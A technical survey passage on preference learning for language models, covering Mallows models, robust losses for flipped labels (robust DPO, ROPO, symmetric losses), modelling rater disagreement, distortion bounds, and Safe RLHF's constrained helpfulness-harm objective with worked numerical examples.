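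Tang and Feng's other example is a Mallows model, which assumes one central ranking for each prompt and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. In the version they use, each step down the central ranking multiplies a response's chance of being the favourite by a number φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, the better of two responses wins 67% of the time, however much better it is. Among three responses, the best is the favourite 57% of the time, the second 29% and the third 14%.

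This model does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. Inserting a response between A and B in the central ranking raises A's odds over B from 2:1 to 4:1. But the model handles duplicates no better than multinomial logit does. If A has 67% of the votes and B has 33%, adding a copy of A just below it in the ranking reduces B to 14%. Under multinomial logit, B would fall to 20%, while with real raters it should stay near 33%. Neither model allows cycles, because both start from a single ordering of the responses.

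For a pair, the Mallows loss is

−log φ × σ(−βh)

where h is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. It levels off when the policy gets a pair badly wrong, as KTO's loss does, whereas DPO's keeps growing.

Tang and Feng (ICLR 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and on prompts like those in training. They report that their methods consistently beat competitive baselines. The Mallows version did well even when it learned only from pairs, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from the shape of the loss rather than from richer feedback.

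## Wrong labels and disagreeing raters

Suppose 70% of the votes on a pair go to answer A and 30% to answer B. The answers could be almost equally good, with every rater leaning slightly towards A. Or A could be clearly better, but some labels could be wrong. If attentive raters would pick A 90% of the time and a quarter of the labels are reversed, A also gets 70% of the votes. Or 70% of raters could firmly prefer A while the other 30% firmly prefer B.

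A developer would want to treat these cases differently. In a near-tie, either answer will do. If the labelling was careless, training should favour A more strongly than the votes do. If two groups of raters disagree, cleaner data won't resolve it, so someone has to decide whether the model should follow the majority, look for a compromise or answer the groups differently.

One vote per rater is not enough to distinguish these cases, however many people vote, because A gets 70% of the votes in all of them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers how forced choices can also hide raters who have no preference. If 40% prefer A and the other 60% choose at random, A again gets 70%.

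Asking the same people twice would help, because members of two firm groups would always repeat their choice, while raters facing a near-tie would do so only 58% of the time. Careless raters also contradict themselves, so distinguishing carelessness from a near-tie takes more data, such as a check by attentive raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) suggests response times, which can indicate how strong a preference is. Without such data, a method has to assume which case applies.

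### Random flips

The usual model of careless labelling assumes that each vote comes out reversed with the same probability ε, whatever the pair. If the true preference for A is p, the recorded share is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that when some labels are flipped, DPO learns q, the preference rate in the flipped data, instead of p, the true rate. If p is 90% and 20% of labels are flipped, q is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The reward gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05.

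Flipping labels at a rate ε below one half never reverses a majority, but it shrinks large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a 20% flip rate, a pair with a true preference of 60% keeps 59% of its reward gap, while a pair at 99% keeps only 29%. A weaker KL penalty therefore can't restore all of DPO's reward gaps at once. It can undo the shrinkage for IPO and Nash learning, since flips shrink every win rate's distance from 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2ε.

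*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found a similar pattern in reward models. Their accuracy was fairly robust to randomly flipped labels, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

The formula describes the case where each pair has many votes. With only one vote per pair, a flipped label marks the wrong response as the winner, and DPO, unlike KTO, does not give that label less weight for contradicting the policy.

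### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Let L(w, l) be the DPO loss for a recorded vote for w over l. Label smoothing hedges by mixing in the loss for the opposite vote:

(1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w)

This keeps the model from becoming too confident, but it does not correct for flipped labels. It effectively adds a second round of random flips, so a recorded share of 74% leads to a learned preference of 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or 64%.

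Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead:

[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average over random flips, this equals the loss on the clean label. To check, suppose the true preference is for w. The record is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the expected loss is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] + ε[(1 − ε)L(l, w) − εL(w, l)]} / (1 − 2ε)

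The two L(l, w) terms cancel. The coefficient of L(w, l) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1 because the numerator simplifies to 1 − 2ε.

For example, with a reward gap of 1 in favour of A and ε = 20%, the loss is −0.02 for a vote for A and 1.65 for a vote for B. If the true label is A, the average loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, which is the ordinary DPO loss for a correct vote. With plentiful votes, robust DPO recovers the original 90% from the recorded 74%.

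The correction makes the loss noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, for a policy built on fixed features and data that cover those features well, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many votes as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times when 40% are. These ratios compare upper bounds, so they indicate the trend more than the exact number of votes needed.

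A negative loss also points to a bigger problem. If every recorded vote on a pair favours A, robust DPO can lower its loss forever by widening the gap. DPO does this too, but the weight it gives the vote shrinks toward zero as the policy comes to agree with it. Robust DPO's weight is always higher by ε/(1 − 2ε), so at 20% flips it never falls below a third. Its loss is correct on average over random flips, but that helps little when a pair has no opposing votes to average in.

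Another option builds the flip rate ε into the predicted probability and minimises −log[(1 − ε)σ(gap) + εσ(−gap)]. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss because its average differs from the clean loss. Its minimum is still at the true preference, though. With 20% flips, a true 90% preference appears as 74% in the labels, and this loss also recovers the 90%. The loss for a single vote can't exceed −log ε, or 1.61 at 20% flips, which limits the effect of a few bad labels. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which is the same model with a flip rate of 5%, because half of the random answers are wrong.

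### Symmetric losses and ROPO

Robust DPO needs to know ε. A symmetric loss does not. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same constant K for every reward gap z. Random flips then turn the expected loss into

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every z, where z is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. If labels are flipped at a uniform rate below one half, the expected symmetric loss has the same minimizer as it would with clean labels. The sigmoid loss, σ(−z), is symmetric with K = 1. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train policies on the sigmoid loss and on the ramp loss, which is a straight slope between two flat ends.

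However, a symmetric loss recovers only the order of the responses, not the size of the gaps between them. With many votes on a pair, the sigmoid loss, like KTO, pushes the model towards certainty in the majority's choice, however small the majority. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough for the trained policy to beat the reference policy on average reward. This is a weak guarantee, and the proof, like Sun and colleagues' defence of Bradley-Terry, assumes that a true reward exists.

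ROPO combines the DPO loss with the sigmoid loss, giving the sigmoid part 14 times the weight in the main experiments. Between rounds of training, it also discards the 20% of examples with the highest loss. For each discarded example, it generates new answers to the prompt, pairs them with the original ones, and adds the lowest-loss pair to the data, with the original answer as the winner.

The table shows what each loss does at a flip rate of 20%.

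| Loss | Preference learned from a 74% recorded share | Effect of a single vote |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | Widens the gap without limit |
| Label smoothing | 64% | Stops at 80% |
| Robust DPO | 90% | Widens the gap without limit, pushing harder than DPO |
| Flips built into the probability | 90% | Widens the gap without limit, but has little effect if it strongly contradicts the policy |
| ROPO's mixed loss | 97% | Widens the gap without limit, but has less effect than under DPO if it strongly contradicts the policy |
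| Sigmoid loss | 100% | Widens the gap without limit, but has little effect if it strongly contradicts the policy |

### Results with artificial flips

Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them with flipped labels, to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO scored 0.99, as high as DPO trained on clean data. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

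This test suits robust DPO well because the researchers chose the flip rate themselves and kept only pairs with a clear difference in true reward. They also compared four reviews of each film with one another, so each review could appear in several pairs and the errors had a chance to average out.

Two later groups tested the methods on UltraFeedback, where each prompt normally has one pair of answers. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and measured win rates against an older OpenAI model. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and compared its answers with reference answers.

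| | Liang: no flips | 20% | 40% | Nishimori: no flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| IPO | 88.5% | 87.3% | 82.9% | – | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid loss | – | – | – | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

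Nishimori and colleagues gave robust DPO the true flip rate, but it still did no better than DPO. A likely reason is the lack of repeated votes. ROPO's loss, which they used without its filtering or new answers, beat DPO at every flip rate. The sigmoid loss did better still, although the ten random seeds behind each figure varied the sampling of answers but not the training.

Both tables suggest that limiting the influence of any one vote is more useful than correcting the average. In Liang and colleagues' breakdown of ROPO, the new loss helped most, although they call filtering the most effective part. With 40% of labels flipped, the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding the filter raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new answers lowered it slightly, to 87.7%.

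ROPO's largest gains were on summaries of Reddit posts. With no labels artificially flipped, Mistral-7B trained with ROPO beat the dataset's preferred summaries 79% of the time, against 63% with DPO. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels were already noisy. But ROPO also trained on extra pairs, so its handling of wrong labels may not explain the whole difference.

### When the flip rate varies

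All of these guarantees assume a uniform flip rate, and robust DPO also needs that rate, ε, as an input. The votes don't determine ε without further assumptions, because a recorded share of 74% fits a true preference of 90% with 20% flips just as well as a true preference of 74% with none. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. If the labels are clean, setting ε to 20% inflates a true 74% preference to 90%.

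A uniform flip rate is also unrealistic because raters are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the flip rate is 40% on a close pair with a true preference of 60%, and 5% on a clear pair with a true preference of 90%. The recorded preferences are then 52% and 86%. Given the correct average flip rate of 22.5%, robust DPO learns 54% for the close pair. For the clear pair, the formula gives an impossible 115%, so the reward gap between the two responses grows without limit.

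Flipped labels do less harm to the ranking when they are more likely on close pairs. If the flip rate depends only on the reward gap, stays below one half and falls as the gap widens, the share of recorded votes for the higher-reward response still rises with the gap. The flips then only change the shape of the noise curve, and Bradley-Terry still ranks the responses correctly if the comparisons are balanced. But the sizes of the gaps are hard to recover, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes that no method can undo flips on close calls. Its method, which gives less weight to suspicious votes, detected flips more reliably the more clear-cut they were.

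Raters could be asked how strong their preferences are. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) collect labels for which of two preferences is stronger. They then require the policy to separate the responses in the stronger pair by at least as much as those in the weaker pair. With labels derived from UltraFeedback's scores, one version classified test pairs about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest baseline. When a language model supplied the labels, only the quality of generated answers improved. These labels can be wrong too, and the researchers also simulated labeling errors that were more likely when the two preferences were similar in strength.

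Errors tied to an irrelevant feature are more dangerous than errors on close pairs because they can reverse the ranking. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to length, which created a bias towards short answers. With 20% or more of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO, which models noise explicitly, did worse than ordinary DPO. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, which also tested flips tied to an irrelevant feature, no method recovered the true direction of preference at a 40% flip rate.

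Nishimori and colleagues allow different flip rates depending on which response comes first in the record. They prove this is equivalent to a uniform rate, since the order is arbitrary and can be shuffled. But their motivating example is a rater who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality, and shuffling can't remove a bias that follows the source of the answer. Suppose attentive raters would prefer GPT-4's answer 40% of the time, and 40% of the votes against it are recorded in its favour. GPT-4 then gets 64% of the recorded votes, and no loss function can recover the true ranking from those votes alone.

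Some methods therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a network module to predict this rate from the responses and how they relate to each other. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows different rates in each direction, both varying by pair. Per-pair rates are more realistic, but a model that can assign any flip rate to any pair can treat any vote as a mistake. Which votes it treats as mistakes then depends on whatever limits the network's flexibility.

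### Modelling disagreement

Correcting apparent errors in labels can also erase real differences between people. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) took the tenth of its data with the smallest average preference difference, treated most of those labels as wrong, and found that reversing them reduced the harm from bad data. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the minority labels as noise. If a population is split 70–30 into groups with firm preferences, this removes the smaller group's disagreement from the training data.

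Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The spread of scores represents everything that affects raters' judgments but is missing from the data, including who the rater is. The model predicts that raters will prefer response A to response B as often as a score drawn at random from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's.

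Suppose two responses have Gaussian score distributions and one averages two points higher than the other. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the better response wins 92% of comparisons. If its own standard deviation is 3 instead, it wins only 74%. A polarising response therefore has win rates closer to 50% than its average score would suggest. With these distributions, a developer can choose responses by a low percentile of their scores instead of the average, to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike. But careless labels on the same kind of response would also pull its win rates towards 50%, so a wide spread doesn't prove that raters disagree.

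*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO as learning how sensitivity to preferences varies across the population. If all the sensitivities are positive, people all consider the same answer better and can differ only in how reliably they choose it.

Mixture methods allow opposed groups. EM-DPO, which Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis developed, assumes a fixed number of hidden rater types and trains a policy for each. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the approach as jointly inferring the types and optimising their policies. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between two steps:

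1. For each rater, estimate the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's share of the population times the probability that its policy assigns to the rater's votes.
2. Train each type's policy with the DPO loss, weighting each rater's votes by those probabilities, and update the population shares.

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, and in a typical comparison one type votes for the shorter response 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. After one vote for the shorter response, the probability that the rater belongs to the first type is 90%. After two such votes, it is 99%. After one vote each way, it is 50%. The method therefore depends on having several votes from each rater.

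Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require sorting raters into types. It fits a small set of reward functions so that the share of them scoring A above B matches the share of people who prefer A. Such a set can represent a preference cycle, since three reward functions can represent three groups of raters.

Once there is a reward for each group, developers still have to combine them. A max-min objective maximises the reward of the worst-off group:

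max over π of min over groups k of E[r_k(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Suppose 70% of the population values answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.6, and the other 30% values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. A has the highest average value, 0.7, but gives the smaller group 0. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy always produces C, which gives both groups 0.6.

This protects minorities, but it gives a group of 1% as much influence as a group of 99%, and a mixture model could create such a group out of careless votes. Rewards also have to be comparable between groups. Bradley-Terry determines only differences in reward within a group, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves every predicted vote unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. Developers need a common baseline, such as each group's average reward under the reference policy, and the choice of baseline affects the result.

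### Identifying types of rater

Whether such groups can be found depends on the feedback. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A > B > C and the other half rank them C > B > A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody had any preference. With one pairwise vote per rater, no amount of data can distinguish these divided raters from raters with no preference.

Asking raters for the best of three answers does distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one. A and C each get half of the votes and B gets none if the population is divided, whereas each answer gets a third if it is indifferent. Full rankings also distinguish the two, because the divided population produces only two of the six possible orders.

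Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state as a general result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden rater types and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. This claim is too strong if developers can link several votes to the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough under mild conditions, and that best-of-three choices are essentially enough in another model. In the example, a member of a firm group who picks A over B always picks B over C, while an indifferent rater does so half the time.

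Three-way rankings can identify rater types only under certain conditions. If the population had six equal camps, one for each possible ranking, a single ranking from each person would look exactly like random answers from indifferent people.

Even if developers only want to maximise average welfare, anonymous pairwise votes can mislead them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that developers cannot learn the average reward from such votes. Suppose 70% of people value A one point above B, the other 30% value it five points below, and everyone votes with logistic noise. A wins 51% of the votes, but its average value is 0.8 points lower than B's.

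### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare training on comparisons can lose. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(user prefers y to y') = σ(β(u(y) − u(y')))

β is the same for everyone. At β = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst possible population and with unlimited votes. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the possible welfare.

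Some loss of average utility is unavoidable. For example, with β = 5 and many possible responses, about 20% of users might value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Votes on every pair then split 50–50, because the few users with a strong preference exactly balance the many with a weak one. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but a method can't identify it from the votes. It can only guess, and will usually pick one of the others.

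Gölz and colleagues prove that with one vote per user and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. If users give several votes, the same limit applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response. Both RLHF and Nash learning meet this condition when there is no KL constraint.

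Nash learning achieves the limit exactly, and the proof is short. σ is a curve, but for utilities between 0 and 1 it lies below a simple linear bound:

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ β[u(y)/4 − c u(y')], where c = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

Averaging over users and responses gives the same bound for two policies, with average utilities in place of u. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. The left-hand side of the bound is therefore at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most D = 1/(4c) times the Nash policy's.

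The same bound gives a weaker guarantee for reward-based methods because the proof has to use it twice. The table summarises the results for large β. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no bound at all |

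With a KL limit, the benchmark is the best policy that stays equally close to the reference policy. The Nash guarantee holds for any reference policy, any limit and any way of choosing pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. RLHF loses its guarantee because a Bradley-Terry fit gives the most weight to the most common comparisons, which may not be the ones that matter for the final policy.

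For example, let β = 10 and suppose that almost everyone values responses a, b and c at 0.1, 0 and 1, but 2 users in 10,000 want only b. Nearly all comparisons are against c. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of its few supporters, so it gets a higher reward than a. If the reference policy hardly ever produces c and the KL limit prevents RLHF from making c much more likely, RLHF chooses b over a, even though a's average utility is 500 times higher.

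This is an extreme case, since c has to be more than 20,000 times as common in the comparisons as a or b. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can do this badly when the compared responses come from the reference policy, as they often do in practice. The "no bound at all" result applies only when developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently.

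Nash learning can do worse than a Bradley-Terry fit in some populations, even though its worst case is better. In an earlier example, 51% of people ranked three answers A > B > C and 49% ranked them B > C > A. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their third at 0. If people always vote for their favourite, Nash learning produces A, with an average utility of 0.51, while a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, with 0.95. If the same people vote with β = 5, A beats B only 32% of the time, because A's supporters barely prefer it and often vote for B. B then beats both rivals, and Nash learning chooses it too. Individual raters' inconsistency shows how much they care, so the guarantee weakens as β rises and their votes become more predictable.

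## Safe RLHF: helpfulness under a limit on harm

A single rater may also have to weigh usefulness against harm, for example when comparing a detailed answer to a dangerous question with a polite refusal. One vote does not show how they weighed the two. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) collect the two judgments separately. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then look for the most helpful policy whose average harm stays below a limit.

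### How raters labelled the data

Raters first judged each answer on its own, labeling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations, self-harm and controversial political topics. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, when the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

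Dai and colleagues also asked raters for an overall preference between the same first-round answers. Raters agreed with each other 61.7% of the time on overall preference, 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. If all raters and pairs were alike, these rates would mean that a rater sides with the majority about 74%, 81% and 79% of the time, respectively. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately therefore removes some of the noise, but much of it remains.

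### The cost model

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, r. The harm data train a cost model, c, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. If y₁ is the more harmful answer in a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, the loss is

−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ c(y₂))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe.

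The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It cannot support a limit on harm by itself, because it depends only on the differences between costs. Adding the same constant to the cost of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, costs of 1, −0.5 and −1 fit the comparisons exactly as well as 4, 2.5 and 2, or −2, −3.5 and −4. A rule to keep costs below zero could therefore forbid every answer or none.

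The safety labels fix the zero point of the cost scale. Suppose y₁ is unsafe with a cost of 1 and y₂ is safe with a cost of −0.5. The comparison between them adds 0.20 to the loss, and their safety labels add 0.31 and 0.47, for a total of 0.99. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged but raises the total to 2.80, mainly because the safe answer now has a positive cost of 2.5.

Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer that has a cost of zero. Under this interpretation, raters would call an answer with a cost of 1 unsafe 73% of the time, and one with a cost of −3 about 5%.

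Safe RLHF also tested a cost model trained on comparisons alone. It predicted 69.5% of the harm comparisons in the test set but only 55.4% of the safety labels, and the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The full first-round cost model, trained on both comparisons and labels, predicted 74.5% of the comparisons and 95.6% of the labels. Training a policy against the score of a plain safety classifier, which uses labels alone, improved harmlessness much less than the full method did.

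### The constrained objective

The objective that Dai and colleagues start from forbids every answer with a positive cost. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limit the average instead. With the KL penalty included, the problem is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ L

where L is the limit and the averages run over prompts as well as answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still presents Safe RLHF in this form.

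The Lagrangian turns the limit into a price. A multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify one more unit of cost:

min over λ of max over π of E[r] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ(E[c] − L)

For any fixed λ, this is standard RLHF with r − λc as the reward, so the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / τ)

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) derives this formula and proves that, with the right λ, it solves the original constrained problem. At the solution, either the average cost equals the limit, or the limit makes no difference and λ is zero.

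Training alternates between two updates:

1. PPO adjusts the policy to raise the reward and lower the cost, with λ as the weight on cost. Dividing the combined update by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from producing huge steps.
2. A moving average of recent costs shows whether the policy meets the limit. The multiplier then changes by log λ ← log λ + αλ(E[c] − L), where α is a step size. It rises while the average cost is too high and falls when there is slack.

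Unlike the formula, the implementation applies the KL penalty to the cost as well as the reward. The penalty's effective strength is therefore τ(1 + λ), which keeps the policy closer to the reference when λ is high.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is detailed and harmful, B is cautious but useful, and C is a refusal. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and their costs are 1, −0.5 and −1. The reference policy is uniform, τ is 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.

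Without the limit, the policy produces A 67% of the time, at an average cost of 0.45. Now start the multiplier at 1. The best policy produces A 27%, B 45% and C 27% of the time, and its average cost is −0.23. That is below the limit, so λ falls. With α = 1 the next value is 0.80, which gives an average cost of −0.10, and the one after that is 0.74. The process settles at about 0.66, where

0.40 × 1 + 0.40 × (−0.5) + 0.20 × (−1) = 0

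| | λ | A | B | C | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Average cost at most 0 | 0.66 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 1.20 |
| Average cost at most −0.63 | 1.98 | 7% | 47% | 46% | −0.63 | 0.60 |
| A forbidden | – | 0% | 73% | 27% | −0.63 | 0.73 |

The policy meets the limit of 0 exactly even though it gives the harmful answer 40% of the time, because the negative costs of the safe answers offset the positive cost of the harmful one. If we read costs as Bradley-Terry scores, raters would call about half of this policy's output unsafe.

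A stricter limit reduces the harm partly by making the policy refuse more often. With the limit at −0.63, the policy refuses 46% of the time. Forbidding A gives the same average cost with 27% refusals and a higher average reward.

Under this limit, scoring a refusal as less harmful can also, perversely, make the policy refuse less often. If the cost model lowers its score for the refusal from −1 to −3 and nothing else changes, each refusal offsets more harm, so the optimal policy produces A 58% of the time instead of 40%.

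### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They ran three rounds of training, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the current model generated three to six answers per prompt, 70 raters labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models and then a new policy. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that drew harmful answers from the latest model and added them to the prompt set. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

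Human raters called 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers. The table shows Beaver-v3's gain over Alpaca-7B in Elo points, with the win rate that each gain implies. (Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale.)

| | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 (89%) | +245 (80%) |
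| Harmlessness | +238 (80%) | +268 (82%) |

These are large improvements on both measures, but they can't all be attributed to the constraint. The later models also had new data, prompts aimed at known weaknesses and a tighter limit on harm, and no ordinary RLHF model went through the same three rounds. In the first round, which allows a better comparison, ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences made the model clearly more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

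The researchers estimated that annotation cost about $70,000 and training equipment about $120,000. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) later reported that, on eight H100 chips, Safe RLHF took 19 hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model, while two methods based on DPO took one hour each.

### Fixed weights

A simpler approach is to choose a weight ν in advance and maximise r − νc. Dai, Pan and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100 in their 2023 preprint of *Safe RLHF*, with GPT-4 as the judge. With weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, training improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

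In theory, the weight doesn't need to change during training, although "Safe RLHF" concludes that it does. A fixed weight equal to the final multiplier gives the same optimal policy. In the example above, setting ν to 0.66 from the start leads to the same policy as the limit of 0. The advantage of the Lagrangian method is that it finds this weight without a search, which matters when each training run is expensive.

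Two other things could explain why Safe RLHF did better than every fixed weight. The grid of weights was coarse, with nothing between 0.5 and 1 or between 2 and 5, so it may have missed the best value. Training also stops before it reaches the optimum, so the result depends on the path taken, and a multiplier that starts high and then falls takes a different path from a constant one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

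### Judging helpfulness and harm separately

Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm separately but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumptions about raters. Its reward and cost models both use Bradley-Terry, so neither can represent cyclic preferences, and both pool their raters. The policy then maximises r − λc, which combines the two scores into a single scalar. The method also assumes that people can judge helpfulness and harm each without regard to the other.

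The higher agreement rates give this assumption some support. However, Dai and colleagues found in preliminary discussions that raters could struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and they wrote two guides to explain the difference. Even with a guide, some answers are hard to judge on each dimension separately. For example, wrong advice about medication is both unhelpful and harmful because it is wrong. The instructions for GPT-4 as a judge of harmlessness also mix the two dimensions, because they call for more helpful information once an answer is safe.

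Separating helpfulness from harm also means that the reward model learns to favour compliance with dangerous requests. Raters giving an overall preference usually prefer refusal, but raters who ignore harm will prefer the detailed answer. Only the cost model discourages compliance, so if it misses a harmful answer, the reward pushes the policy towards that answer.

### A limit on the average

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls it "safety compensation" when safe answers offset harmful ones. In the paper's example, a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is clearly unsafe.

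The underlying problem also led Azar and colleagues to replace log-odds with win rates in IPO. Costs are log-odds, so they have no lower bound. An answer with a cost of −5 already has less than a 1% chance of an unsafe label. Lowering its cost to −10 makes almost no difference to safety, but it lets the costs of other answers rise by a total of 5 points without raising the average. In Peng and colleagues' example, the average probability of an unsafe label is about 50%.

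The training data can make this worse. By the third round, about 83% of the pairs contained two safe answers. Comparisons within these pairs train the cost model to spread the scores of safe answers further apart, and very low scores for some of them allow more harm within the limit.

Peng and colleagues also tested this problem in practice, using a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make it safer. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, its average cost fell to −6.9, but the cost model still classified 23% of its answers as unsafe. They propose penalising only positive costs, so that safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones.

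Dai and colleagues knew that limiting the average was a relaxation, and they describe L as a way to control the probability of harmful answers. Tightening L to −3 is consistent with that. Beaver-v3's 2.45% rate of harm shows that the rate can be low under an average limit, but the limit does not determine it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that training will meet the limit.

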